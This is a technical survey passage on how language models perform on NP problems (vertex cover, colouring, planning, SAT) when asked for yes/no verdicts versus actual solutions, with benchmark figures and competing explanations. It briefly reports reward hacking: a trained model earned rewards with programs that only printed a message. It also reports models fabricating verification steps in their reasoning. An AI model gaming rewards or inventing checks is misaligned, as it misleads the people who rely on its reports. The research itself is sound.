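A graph consists of vertices and edges, and each edge joins two vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the edges are corridors and the vertices are junctions, guards at the junctions in a vertex cover can watch every corridor. Because covers differ in size, the problem has three forms. The table shows them for a ring of five vertices, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1.

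| Form | Request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Does a cover of at most 3 vertices exist? | yes |
| Search | Give a cover of at most 3 vertices, or say that none exists. | 1, 3, 4 |
| Optimisation | Give the smallest cover. | 1, 3, 4 |

Colouring and routing problems have the same three forms. A valid colouring gives the two ends of every edge different colours, and the bound limits the number of colours. In the travelling salesman problem, the bound limits the total length of the tour. *On the Support Geometry and Complexity of LABS* (2026) uses the general term "threshold decision problem" for the question of whether any allowed solution has an objective value of at most B.

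Yes/no answers are enough to find the size of the smallest cover. For the ring, the size must lie between 0 and 5. The first question is whether a cover of at most 2 vertices exists (no), then at most 4 (yes), then at most 3 (yes), so the minimum is 3. Each answer roughly halves the range, so finding the minimum takes at most 7 questions for a graph with 100 vertices, and at most 20 for a tour whose length is a whole number below one million. A self-reduction can then build a cover of that size or a tour of that length. As with satisfiability, the method needs a decider that makes no mistakes. If a model always answered "yes", for example, the search would give zero as the size of the smallest cover for every graph.

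A cover of 3 vertices is a witness for the decision form, and anyone can check it against the five edges. Proving that 3 is the minimum also requires a "no" to the question of whether 2 vertices are enough, and NP guarantees short witnesses only for "yes" answers. Some "no" answers do have short proofs. In the ring, each vertex touches two edges, so two vertices can touch at most four of the five. Similarly, five vertices that are all joined to one another prove that four colours are too few. But as with unsatisfiable formulas, nobody knows a type of proof that stays short for every graph.

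An examiner therefore needs to know the optimum to mark an optimisation answer. The model also has more to get right, so a low optimisation score next to a high yes/no score isn't a decision-search gap in the sense used for satisfiability.

Two benchmarks show how much it matters to require a solution that is nearly optimal as well as valid. In *ConstraintBench* (2026), six models tried 200 optimisation tasks. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every constraint in 65.0 percent of the tasks, and its valid solutions achieved 95.2 percent of the best possible value. But the models found solutions that were both valid and nearly optimal in only 8.5 to 30.5 percent of tasks. This range is compatible with the 95.2 percent figure because getting within 5 or 10 percent of the optimum is often easy once a model has a valid solution. In *SCHEDBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 met every constraint in 61.5 percent of scheduling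 problems, and its median valid schedule was 9.5 percent worse than the optimum.

### Formulas translated into graphs and packings

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models give the same answer when a formula appears as a different kind of problem. They translated their matched pairs of formulas into vertex cover problems and three-dimensional packing problems. A small enough cover or a valid packing exists exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

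In the textbook translation from 3-SAT to vertex cover, each variable becomes two joined vertices, one for x and one for ¬x, and each clause becomes a triangle with one corner for each of its literals. Another edge links each corner to the matching literal's vertex. Any cover needs at least one vertex from each pair and two from each triangle, so a cover of n + 2m vertices, for n variables and m clauses, has exactly one from each pair and two from each triangle. The vertex included from each pair marks the true literal. The corner left out of each triangle must link to a vertex in the cover, so each clause has a true literal.

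On vertex cover, models gave the same verdict as on the original formula in 75.3 percent of cases. When the verdicts differed, the one on the formula was right 73 percent of the time, so overall accuracy was about 11 points higher on formulas. GPT-5's pair score fell from 0.79 on formulas with 25 variables to about 0.27 on the equivalent graphs, close to the 0.25 expected from coin tosses.

The verdicts on packing and on the formula agreed in 80.2 percent of cases. When they differed, the verdict on the formula was right 53 percent of the time, so average accuracy was almost the same for both. Reasoning models still had higher pair scores on formulas than on packing.

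Zhang and colleagues interpret the agreement as a sign that models apply stable decision rules across representations. A bias toward answering "yes" would also produce it. If a model answered "yes" to 86 percent of formulas and, independently, to 86 percent of graphs, its answers would match about 76 percent of the time. With 89 percent "yes" answers on each, they would match about 80 percent of the time. Most of the models performed near chance on vertex cover, so their agreement probably comes more from giving the same default answer in both representations than from applying the same reasoning.

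GPT-5's pair score may be lower on graphs simply because the problems are longer. The textbook translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses into a graph with 332 vertices and 589 edges, and the question is whether 213 vertices can cover it. Flipping one literal in the formula moves a single edge, so the two graphs in a pair can differ in one edge out of 589. A witness is also much longer, since it lists up to 213 vertices instead of 25 truth values.

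The researchers propose that a model's performance on satisfiability sets an upper limit on its performance on problems that translate into it. They argue that a program that translates a problem into a formula, decides the formula and translates the result back can be right only if it decides the formula correctly. But a model can colour a graph directly, without translating it, and a graph that is easy to colour may become a long, awkward formula. The vertex cover test can't show whether this limit holds because every graph in it began as a formula, which gives the formulas an advantage. A fairer test would also start from ordinary graphs and translate them into formulas.

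*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) tested language models on colouring, travelling salesman and knapsack problems, presented both in textbook terms and as everyday situations. Most models did worse on the everyday versions. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B showed no systematic loss, but they scored more than 20 points lower on some everyday versions.

In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues made matched pairs from graph colouring problems in a public library. On problems of size 30, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and a pair score of 0.60. They present the difference as evidence that accuracy overstates reasoning ability. However, the reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5 was right on about 76 percent of one kind of graph and 78 percent of the other. If success on the two graphs in a pair is independent, those rates give a pair score of 0.59, so the lower score is what one would expect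 from requiring two correct answers. The accuracy and pair score also imply that GPT-5 got both graphs wrong in only about 6 percent of pairs, so it was clearly not guessing, and its similar rates on the two kinds of graph show no noticeable bias toward "yes".

The vertex cover and packing prompts asked for a verdict and, if the answer was "yes", a solution in the same reply. This design could measure how often a correct "yes" came with a valid cover or packing, but the article doesn't give those rates. It does report that higher pair scores on packing coincided with more valid solutions. The article establishes how yes/no answers change between representations, but the size of the decision-search gap on these problems remains unknown.

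### NPHardEval and its two forms of colouring and routing

*NPHardEval* (Fan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that poses some of the same problems in more than one form. It was first released in December 2023 and has nine tasks with 100 questions each. Two problems, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem, appear in both a yes/no form and what the paper calls an optimisation form.

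| Problem | Yes/no form | "Optimisation" form | Sizes in both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Is a colouring with k colours possible? | Give every vertex a colour. | 6 to 15 vertices, 6 to 24 edges on average |
| Travelling salesman | Is there a tour within a given distance? | Give the shortest tour. | 4 to 13 cities |

The two forms have matching problem sizes at each level, but nothing in the design indicates that they used the same graphs and cities. A direct comparison of their scores would include some chance variation between the sets of problems.

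The colouring task is the search form with a generous bound, so it isn't really an optimisation problem either. The printed example has six vertices and four edges and needs only two colours, but the prompt allows four, and a random colouring would succeed about 32 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's printed reply nevertheless gives the same colour to both ends of three of the four edges, and its explanation refers to an edge between vertices 2 and 4 that doesn't exist.

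Fan and colleagues tested 12 models and gave harder levels more weight in the score. The average score was 0.24 for the three tasks with fast algorithms, 0.25 for the three in the NP-complete group and 0.02 for the three in the NP-hard group. They report the scores for the colouring and routing tasks only in charts. Their description of the charts is consistent with higher scores on the yes/no forms. For example, only Claude 2 and GPT-4 Turbo solved any of the shortest-tour problems, while several more models had some success deciding whether a tour fit within the bound.

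The drop from 0.25 to 0.02 is weak evidence of a large decision-search gap. The two averages cover partly different problems. The NP-complete group contains the two yes/no tasks and a knapsack task, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The NP-hard group contains the other forms of colouring and routing and a meeting-scheduling task. More importantly, answering the two yes/no tasks by coin toss and failing every knapsack problem would score about 0.33, above the models' average. Some models lost points for unreadable answers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that lucky true/false answers may have inflated the scores in this group.

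### Graphs that cannot be coloured

Newer benchmarks tend to merge the two forms by including unsolvable problems and requiring either a solution or a statement that none exists. In *GraphOmni* (2025), for instance, models must decide whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. A "yes" counts as correct only if the model also gives a valid cycle. Open models performed near chance on the benchmark's harder problems, while closed reasoning models did much better but still made errors.

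Heyman and Zylberberg studied small graphs in more detail in *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025). The largest graphs had eight vertices and four available colours. Heyman and Zylberberg ranked the colourable graphs by how often a simple program succeeded in colouring them one vertex at a time without backtracking. Each model answered every prompt five times.

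o1-mini and R1 were better at recognising that a graph couldn't be coloured than at finding a colouring. On colourable eight-vertex graphs that the simple program solved less than half the time, o1-mini was wrong in about 16 percent of replies and R1 in about 10.5 percent. On somewhat easier graphs, the rates were about 4.5 and 3 percent. o1-mini rarely failed to recognise a graph that couldn't be coloured, and R1 almost never did, apart from one group of graphs presented as a story. Four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed on more than 60 percent of the harder colourable graphs of this size.

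The contrast with satisfiability may come from the choice of graphs. Almost every uncolourable graph in the test contains a group of vertices that are all joined to one another, with one more vertex than there are colours. This group proves that the graph can't be coloured, and a model can find it by looking at a small part of the graph. Unsatisfiable formulas in random 3-SAT tests usually have no such short proof. A follow-up, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), attributes many mistakes to features that models invent. An invented edge can make a colourable graph seem uncolourable but not the reverse, which fits the pattern of errors in o1-mini and R1.

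The same experiment compared a prompt asking whether a valid colouring was possible with one instructing the model to give a colouring or say that this was impossible. Where the results differed clearly, the four conventional models tended to do worse with the second prompt, especially on uncolourable graphs, apparently because a request for a solution made them less likely to answer "no". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception on six-vertex graphs. Both prompts requested a colouring if one existed, so the comparison tests the effect of emphasis and does not fully compare decision with search.

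### When the default answer is "no"

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, found a much stronger tendency to answer "no". They tested models on colouring with three colours and on minor-embedding, a problem from quantum computing. In minor-embedding, the task is to decide whether the network of variables in a problem fits onto the network of a quantum chip, where several connected sites can represent one variable. About half the problems of each kind had no solution. The table gives accuracy in percent. The third figure is the guess-corrected score, the sum of the first two minus 100.

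| Model | Colouring: solvable / unsolvable / corrected | Embedding: solvable / unsolvable / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 / 99.8 / 5.7 | 61.2 / 95.8 / 57.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 23.5 / 99.2 / 22.7 | 42.4 / 100 / 42.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.3 / 99.2 / 0.5 | 79.0 / 67.0 / 46.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.9 / 71.7 / −1.4 | 74.2 / 36.0 / 10.2 |

GPT-5.2 was right about nearly every uncolourable graph and wrong about nearly every colourable one. Its corrected score was 5.7, so it could hardly tell the two apart. The label "infeasibility detection" suggests that the figures for solvable problems measure how often a model recognised that a solution existed. If they also required a valid solution, some of the failures would be faulty colourings instead of false claims that no colouring existed.

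Llama-3.3-70B's default answer depends on the problem. In the tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues, it leaned towards "yes" on 2-SAT, labelling 88 percent of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. Here it leaned towards "no" on graph colouring, recognising 99.2 percent of uncolourable graphs but only 1.3 percent of colourable ones. A study of only one of these problems would therefore miss the opposite bias on the other. On embedding, both Llama and DeepSeek V3.2 did better on solvable problems than on unsolvable ones.

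The corrected scores on embedding are higher, but the task may have required less reasoning than they suggest. Wang and colleagues identified some unsolvable cases with simple counting rules, such as a problem having too many links for the chip. A model could recognise these cases by their size without searching for an embedding. After training on 10,000 labelled problems, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters scored 98.0 percent on solvable embedding problems and 99.0 percent on unsolvable ones without writing out any reasoning.

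### Plans that do not exist

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Planning in general is probably harder than anything in NP, because the shortest plan can be exponentially long, but it belongs to NP if the plan's length has a polynomial limit. A planner should also recognise when no plan can work.

Language models rarely recognise that a planning task is unsolvable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested several agent designs on ten unsolvable tasks, and the agents recognised the impossibility in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 percent). Agents that wrote the whole plan in advance accounted for 22 of these successes, 13 of which came from a single task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the agents wrongly said only once that no plan existed. Agents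 still tended to attempt a plan for unsolvable tasks under more elaborate methods, including one that used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt.

If every attempt at a plan counts as a "yes", the agents correctly classified 99.9 percent of solvable tasks and 8.9 percent of unsolvable ones, which gives a guess-corrected score of about 9 percent. An agent that found valid plans for more than 9 percent of the solvable tasks would therefore score higher on finding plans than on telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. SATQuest's pair scores on formulas were also higher for finding solutions than for answering the yes/no question.

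*Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) found that all the models in an earlier set had similar trouble recognising problems that have no plan. Llama-3.3-70B did best overall. It scored 77 percent for valid plans and 64 percent for optimal ones when the prompt described the problem at length, and 60 and 46 percent when the prompt was concise. Its lead came largely from recognising problems that had no plan, so even a score for valid plans can depend heavily on correct "no" answers.

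### Newer models that can write code

The newest study, *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 models on writing programs to solve NP-complete problems, each paired with a similar problem that has a fast algorithm. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed every test for 68.4 percent of the NP-complete problems and 94.4 percent of the easier ones. The model scored 52.4 percent on colouring with three colours and 100 percent with two, and 76.9 percent on satisfiability with three literals per clause and 97.4 percent with two. Across the models, giving the programs ten times as much time to run raised accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 percent, so slow programs explain few of the failures.

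In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) required agents to submit a witness that a program could check. The agents could write and run code. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an average of 25 of the 36 test cases from NP, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra on 19.7. Every case had a solution, so the answer to the yes/no question would always have been "yes", and the test measures only solution finding.

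The researchers also selected cases that each had a hidden structure that made a fast solution possible. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved every case within ten minutes when given a description of that structure and a reference solution, so its failures in the main test came on problems it could solve with help. Those failures don't show how well it would do on random graphs or formulas without such structure, or whether it could recognise a problem that has no solution.

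## Competing explanations of the gap

A language model may do better at yes/no questions than at finding solutions because it judges formulas by surface features such as length, guesses "yes" when it has no solution, makes a slip while writing out a correct solution, or stops searching too early. It may also be able to tell that a solution exists without finding one. The published results best fit a combination of unfinished searches and guesses. Slips probably contribute, but the main studies don't report the figures needed to say how much. There is little evidence that any of the tested models can recognise satisfiable formulas that they can't solve.

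### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of the prompt that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable but doesn't help anyone find a solution. In random 3-SAT, the clearest example is clause density. In the 75-variable test by Zhang and colleagues, the formulas at each of three of the five densities were either nearly all satisfiable or nearly all unsatisfiable. Someone who learned the more common answer at each density would score at least about 80 percent on the yes/no question without reading the clauses, but would find no solutions.

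The formulas that Hazra and colleagues generated contain similar cues. About 23 percent of the formulas in their 3-SAT set have a density below 2.6, and all of these are satisfiable, so "yes" is always the right answer for them. They suggest that language models may also associate long prompts with unsatisfiable formulas. Problems in ordinary language have the same weakness. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found that the sentences in a random set have a close to one-half chance of all being true together only when the ratio of constraints to variables lies in a narrow band. Outside that band, the ratio alone usually predicts the answer.

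Neural networks can come to depend on such cues even when the task has a simple exact method. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Honghua Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. BERT was almost perfect on new problems generated by the same random procedure as its training problems, but did much worse on problems of the same type generated in a different way. One of the cues was the number of rules, since a statement is more likely to follow when there are more of them. The researchers also worked out by hand a set of weights with which BERT solves the task correctly, so the network was capable of a correct method that training had failed to find.

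Other features predict satisfiability even where density does not. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition* (2012), Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown classified random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold with about 70 percent accuracy, using only features that a program can compute quickly. A decision tree with two features did almost as well. Serrano and colleagues' network reached 60 percent on competition formulas with up to 1,500 variables, and they cite another that reached 61 percent on formulas with up to 60 variables. A language model that had learned features like these would have a large decision-search gap, because the features carry no information about the value of any variable.

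If cues caused the gap, it should shrink in matched pairs, where the cues are useless. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) takes this control further by using "twins", pairs of similarly built problems in which one is satisfiable and the other is not. Some of these twins are systems of equations that no counting rule over three variables can distinguish.

The evidence from language models mostly counts against density as the cause. In the 75-variable test, most models called nearly every formula satisfiable at every density. A model that relied on density would have changed its answer at the highest densities. The five weaker models in Hazra and colleagues' 2024 study also did badly at high densities. Results from SATBench count against length as the cause. If models took a long list of conditions as a sign of conflict, their accuracy on unsatisfiable puzzles should have risen as the puzzles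 got longer, but average accuracy fell.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are more likely to have relied on density, because their verdicts changed with it. But GPT-5 also classified both formulas correctly in 79 percent of matched pairs with 25 variables, which it couldn't have done from density alone. In SATQuest, all the formulas have the same density and half of those of each size are satisfiable, so neither density nor length predicts the answer. Yet o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B still recognised 9 to 13 percentage points more of the satisfiable formulas than they solved. The models may have used subtler features, like those of Xu and colleagues, but changing a literal or two would leave most such features nearly the same, so they are unlikely to produce a high pair score.

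### Guessing and yes-bias

If guessing causes the gap, correcting the decision score for guesses should remove it, and in SATQuest it does. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' results for formulas in logical notation. The raw gap is the percentage of satisfiable formulas that the model recognised as satisfiable minus the percentage it solved. The corrected decision score is the model's recall on satisfiable formulas plus its recall on unsatisfiable ones, minus 100.

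| Model | Raw gap | Corrected decision score | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 9 | 61 | 86 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13 | 76 | 76 |
| QwQ-32B | 9 | 75 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55 | 21 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76 | 2 | 15 |

Across all nine models and four formats, the corrected decision score is higher than the search score in only three of 36 combinations, and never by more than 5 points.

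This doesn't show that the models found searching easier than deciding, because yes-bias distorts the corrected score and SATQuest's search prompt implies that a solution exists. A fairer test is whether guessing alone could produce the uncorrected scores.

Guessing on the formulas it can't settle could explain R1's gap. Suppose R1 settled 76 percent of the formulas of each kind, which is the share of satisfiable formulas it solved, and guessed "yes" on 54 percent of the rest. It would then be right on 89 percent of satisfiable formulas and 87 percent of unsatisfiable ones, which match its actual scores. GPT-4.1's scores fit a model that solves 54 percent of satisfiable formulas, refutes 31 percent of unsatisfiable ones and says "yes" to 98 percent of the others. An account with this many adjustable numbers can fit most results, so the fit for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence. The fit for R1 is stronger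 evidence because a single adjustable number, the rate of "yes" guesses, reproduces two scores. Neither model's scores require an ability to recognise solutions that the model can't find.

The same arithmetic applies when a model has a solver to do the search. When Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5 9B on SATBench without the reward for an accurate translation, 91.2 percent of its answers were right, but only 80.6 percent of the formulas it gave the solver were equivalent to the original. If every equivalent formula led to a right answer, the faulty ones did so about 55 percent of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Some of the programs only loaded a solver and printed a message saying so. With the reward, 97.2 percent of the answers and 94.0 percent of the formulas were correct, and on the same assumption the faulty formulas again led to the right answer about half the time.

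The clearest exception is o4-mini. In Wei and colleagues' SATBench results, it gave unsupported "yes" answers more often on satisfiable puzzles than on unsatisfiable ones. Guessing at a constant rate would not produce this difference.

Guessing can add less to the scores of newer models, because they leave fewer puzzles unsolved. Sun and Meel report that GPT-5.6 Luna labelled 92 percent of their SATBench test puzzles correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 93 percent. If the models guessed at random on every puzzle they hadn't solved, they solved about 84 and 86 percent, and guessing added about 8 and 7 points. Sun and Meel did not check whether the "yes" answers came with valid solutions, so the models' actual gap is unknown.

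### Bookkeeping errors

A model may search correctly but then write down a wrong value, or overlook one clause when it checks its work. It would get credit for answering "yes" but not for the solution, even though it reached that "yes" through mostly correct reasoning rather than by guessing.

Such slips should be detectable from the assignments. Near the 3-SAT threshold, each variable occurs in about 13 clauses. If a model finds a solution but writes one value wrongly, it breaks only the clauses in which that variable supplied the only true literal, about two on average. A random assignment violates about one clause in eight, which is about 40 of the 320 clauses in a formula with 75 variables but only about 5 of the 43 in one with 10 variables. Slips are therefore much easier to distinguish from random assignments in large formulas. The main studies report whether each assignment was valid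 but not how many clauses the invalid ones violated, although a checking program could easily count them.

Even a low count of violated clauses would not prove that the model made a slip. Simple greedy methods often reach assignments that violate only a few clauses, without anything close to a full search. GPT-4o came within one changed value of a solution this way on the formula that Hazra and colleagues analysed in detail. A better analysis would count the violated clauses and also check whether the model had a valid assignment at any point in its chain of thought.

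The chains of thought do contain slips, such as R1 overlooking clauses. In Zhao and colleagues' audit of search replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a "logic error", meaning an honest attempt with a concrete mistake, in 35 percent of QwQ-32B's replies, 20 percent of R1's and 5 percent of o3-mini's. For all three models, it labelled more replies "fabricated execution" than "logic error". The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a model that misreads a clause and one that invents a check may both write that the clause holds.

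These errors become more common as problems get harder. The audit covered the search form and three harder tasks, with problems grouped by how many choices a conventional solver had to make. From the easiest group to the hardest, the share of replies with fabricated steps or invented shortcuts rose from 10 to 69 percent for o3-mini, from 52 to 100 percent for QwQ-32B, and from 66 to 88 percent for R1.

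The 2-SAT results of Es-sebbani and colleagues also suggest that models make more mistakes per step as the work gets longer. GPT-OSS-120B gave valid assignments for 83 percent of formulas that required matching five pairs of variables, which corresponds to about 96 percent accuracy per pair. At that rate, it should have succeeded on 40 percent of formulas with 25 pairs, but it succeeded on only 8 percent, which corresponds to about 90 percent accuracy per pair. Copying errors at a fixed rate can't explain a drop this steep.

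### Early stopping

When a model stops before finishing its search, its default answer determines whether a gap appears. If the formula is satisfiable, a model that answers "no" is wrong on both forms, while one that answers "yes" gets credit on the decision form only.

Early stopping leaves some satisfiable formulas unsolved, and yes-bias then leads the model to answer "yes" to some of these, which is correct. If a model solves a share k of satisfiable formulas and answers "yes" to a share q of the rest, its gap on satisfiable formulas is (1 − k)q. When q is 90 percent, the gap is 54 points if the model solves 40 percent of the formulas and 18 points if it solves 80 percent. A larger token limit should shrink the gap, as long as the model uses the extra tokens to search.

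The comparison between R1 and V3 fits this prediction. R1 writes much longer chains of thought than its base model, and its gap in the table above is much smaller. But R1's training may also have changed how well it searches, so the difference can't be attributed to length alone. The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' training experiment, in which Qwen2.5 7B's replies grew longer as it learned to find more solutions. The researchers also didn't measure the model's yes/no answers after training.

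R1's unfinished searches provide more direct evidence. The R1-trained Qwen 32B scored higher on the search form, which may be another sign if models are less likely to stop when the prompt implies that a solution exists. In two of SATQuest's harder tasks, o3-mini gave shorter replies to the most difficult problems, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that it had abandoned complete reasoning.

But more tokens don't always help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* found no reliable benefit from longer reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues' audit found that long replies often contained invented checks. If a model uses its extra tokens this way, a higher token limit won't shrink the gap.

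To test the explanation properly, an experimenter would pose both the yes/no question and the request for a solution on the same formulas, under several token limits, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000. Knowing how much work each formula requires would also help. *Attention at Absolute Zero* uses unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas in which the contradiction is a chain with a known number of implications. It also limits the number of loops a network may run, to seven or eight at the largest training size. An experimenter could test language models on the same kind of formula, with a token limit in place of the loop limit.

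### Deciding without constructing

A solver can sometimes prove that a solution exists without finding it. Each clause with three different variables excludes one eighth of all assignments, so seven such clauses can never exclude them all. A solver can therefore correctly answer "yes" to any 3-SAT formula with seven such clauses without setting any variables. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for formulas near the threshold, but a neural network might learn an approximate one.

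Selsam, Lamm and colleagues ran the classic test of this idea with NeuroSAT, a neural network from 2018 described in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. They trained it on matched pairs of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables and labelled each formula only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Zhao and colleagues later adapted the method of generating these pairs for SATQuest.

NeuroSAT keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each literal and each clause. In each round, it updates each clause's vector using the vectors of the literals in that clause, and each literal's vector using those of its negation and the clauses that contain it. After the last round, it computes a vote from each literal's vector and uses the votes to predict whether the formula is satisfiable.

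NeuroSAT correctly classified 85 percent of formulas with 40 variables, including 96 percent of the unsatisfiable ones and 73 percent of the satisfiable ones. The literals' votes began as weakly "unsatisfiable", and on many satisfiable formulas they switched abruptly to a confident "satisfiable" after a number of rounds. By then, the literals' vectors had separated into two groups, which usually corresponded to true and false. Reading the groups as values gave a satisfying assignment for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas.

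NeuroSAT's decision-search gap on satisfiable formulas was only about 3 points, although it was never trained on solutions. It had learned to answer "yes" by finding a solution. It could also solve larger formulas than those in its training set when it ran for more rounds, as one would expect if it was searching for solutions.

NeuroSAT shows that training on yes/no answers can produce a solver, but not that it always will. Its design mirrors the structure of a formula, and its matched training pairs kept it from succeeding through surface cues or a default answer. Language models learn from text without either of these conditions. Training on yes/no answers can also reward a model that hasn't solved the problem. Without the translation reward, Sun and Meel's model earned many of its rewards for correct yes/no answers without producing a correct formula.

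There is little evidence that language models can decide whether a solution exists without constructing one. The best example is o4-mini's answers in SATBench, but errors in GPT-4o's marking could account for some of them. R1's gap in the 2025 study by Hazra and colleagues may not come from a separate yes/no question, and R1's SATQuest scores are consistent with guessing on the formulas it couldn't settle.

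Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs provide some evidence against the idea. Their prompt left conventional models little room to work before answering, so an ability to detect satisfiability directly should have shown in the results. But with 25 or more variables, those models were right about half the time.

A more direct test would examine the model's internal activity, as Selsam and colleagues did with NeuroSAT. An experimenter could train a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to predict whether a formula is satisfiable. The formulas should come from matched pairs, so that the probe can't rely on density, and the model should have failed to solve them in repeated attempts. If the probe still predicted satisfiability well above chance, the model would have information about it beyond the solutions it can find. If a second probe could recover the values of a satisfying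 assignment, the model would have found a solution but failed to write it down, which would point to bookkeeping instead. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest scoring snapshots of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

### What transformers can compute

Known theoretical results give no reason to think that transformers can compute yes/no answers more easily than solutions, though such a difference could also explain the gap.

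A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass can compute only what circuits in a class called TC⁰ can. These circuits have the same depth however long the input is, so they can't follow an arbitrarily long sequence of dependent steps one at a time. So a transformer that must answer immediately probably can't solve 2-SAT in general. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a chain of thought removes this limit.

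For a model that answers without a chain of thought, these results favour the search form, if either, so they do not support a gap in favour of the decision form. A "yes" takes one pass, but an assignment to 75 variables takes at least 75, and each pass can use the values already written. In a formula that begins x₁ ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) and continues in the same way, a model can write the correct value for each variable by looking at the one before. To decide whether such a formula contains a contradiction at the far end, it would have to follow the whole sequence in a single pass. If a single pass could decide every formula, the model could also find solutions through self-reduction.

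A chain of thought narrows the gap between answering yes/no questions and finding solutions. When the transformer that Pan and colleagues designed answers "yes", its chain of thought already contains values that satisfy the formula, so finding the solution takes no further search.

A model that could decide whether a formula is satisfiable without finding an assignment would need more work to find one, but self-reduction limits that work to n + 1 decisions for n variables. The extra decisions could still matter under a token limit. With ten variables and 32,000 tokens, for example, R1 would have about 2,900 tokens for each of 11 decisions. A gap from this source would again depend on the token limit and should shrink as the limit rises.

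All these theorems are about what some set of weights can compute, and training may not find those weights. Pan and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on examples of their search procedure. The trained models did well on new kinds of formulas at the sizes used in training, but were unreliable on larger ones. That weakness would lower scores on both yes/no questions and solution finding, so it doesn't predict a gap either.

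### The explanations compared

The table compares the explanations with the four main sets of experiments. Several explanations may be true of the same model. Early stopping, for example, produces a gap only if the model also tends to answer "yes".

| Explanation | If it is right | Random 3-SAT (Hazra and colleagues) | SATQuest (Zhao and colleagues) | SATBench (Wei and colleagues) | Matched pairs (Zhang and colleagues) |
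|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | The gap shrinks when density and length don't predict the answer | Possible for GPT-4; unlikely for the other 2024 models | Against: a gap remains at fixed density | Against: longer unsatisfiable puzzles got more wrong "yes" answers | Against for most models, which ignored density |
| Guessing and yes-bias | The gap disappears after correction | Supported for the weaker 2024 models; unclear for R1 | Supported in 33 of 36 combinations | Supported, except for o4-mini | Supported: most models were near 50 percent on larger pairs |
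| Bookkeeping errors | Invalid assignments are a slip away from a solution | Slips in R1's reasoning; no counts | False checks in the audit; no counts | No counts | No counts |
| Early stopping | The gap shrinks with more tokens | Seen in R1's reasoning; limit not varied | Indirect support from R1-trained Qwen 32B | Not tested | Not tested; GPT-5 often ran out of time |
| Deciding without constructing | The model beats chance on pairs it can't solve | Unclear: possibly no separate yes/no question | Not needed to explain the scores | Some support from o4-mini | Against for conventional models; open for GPT-5 |
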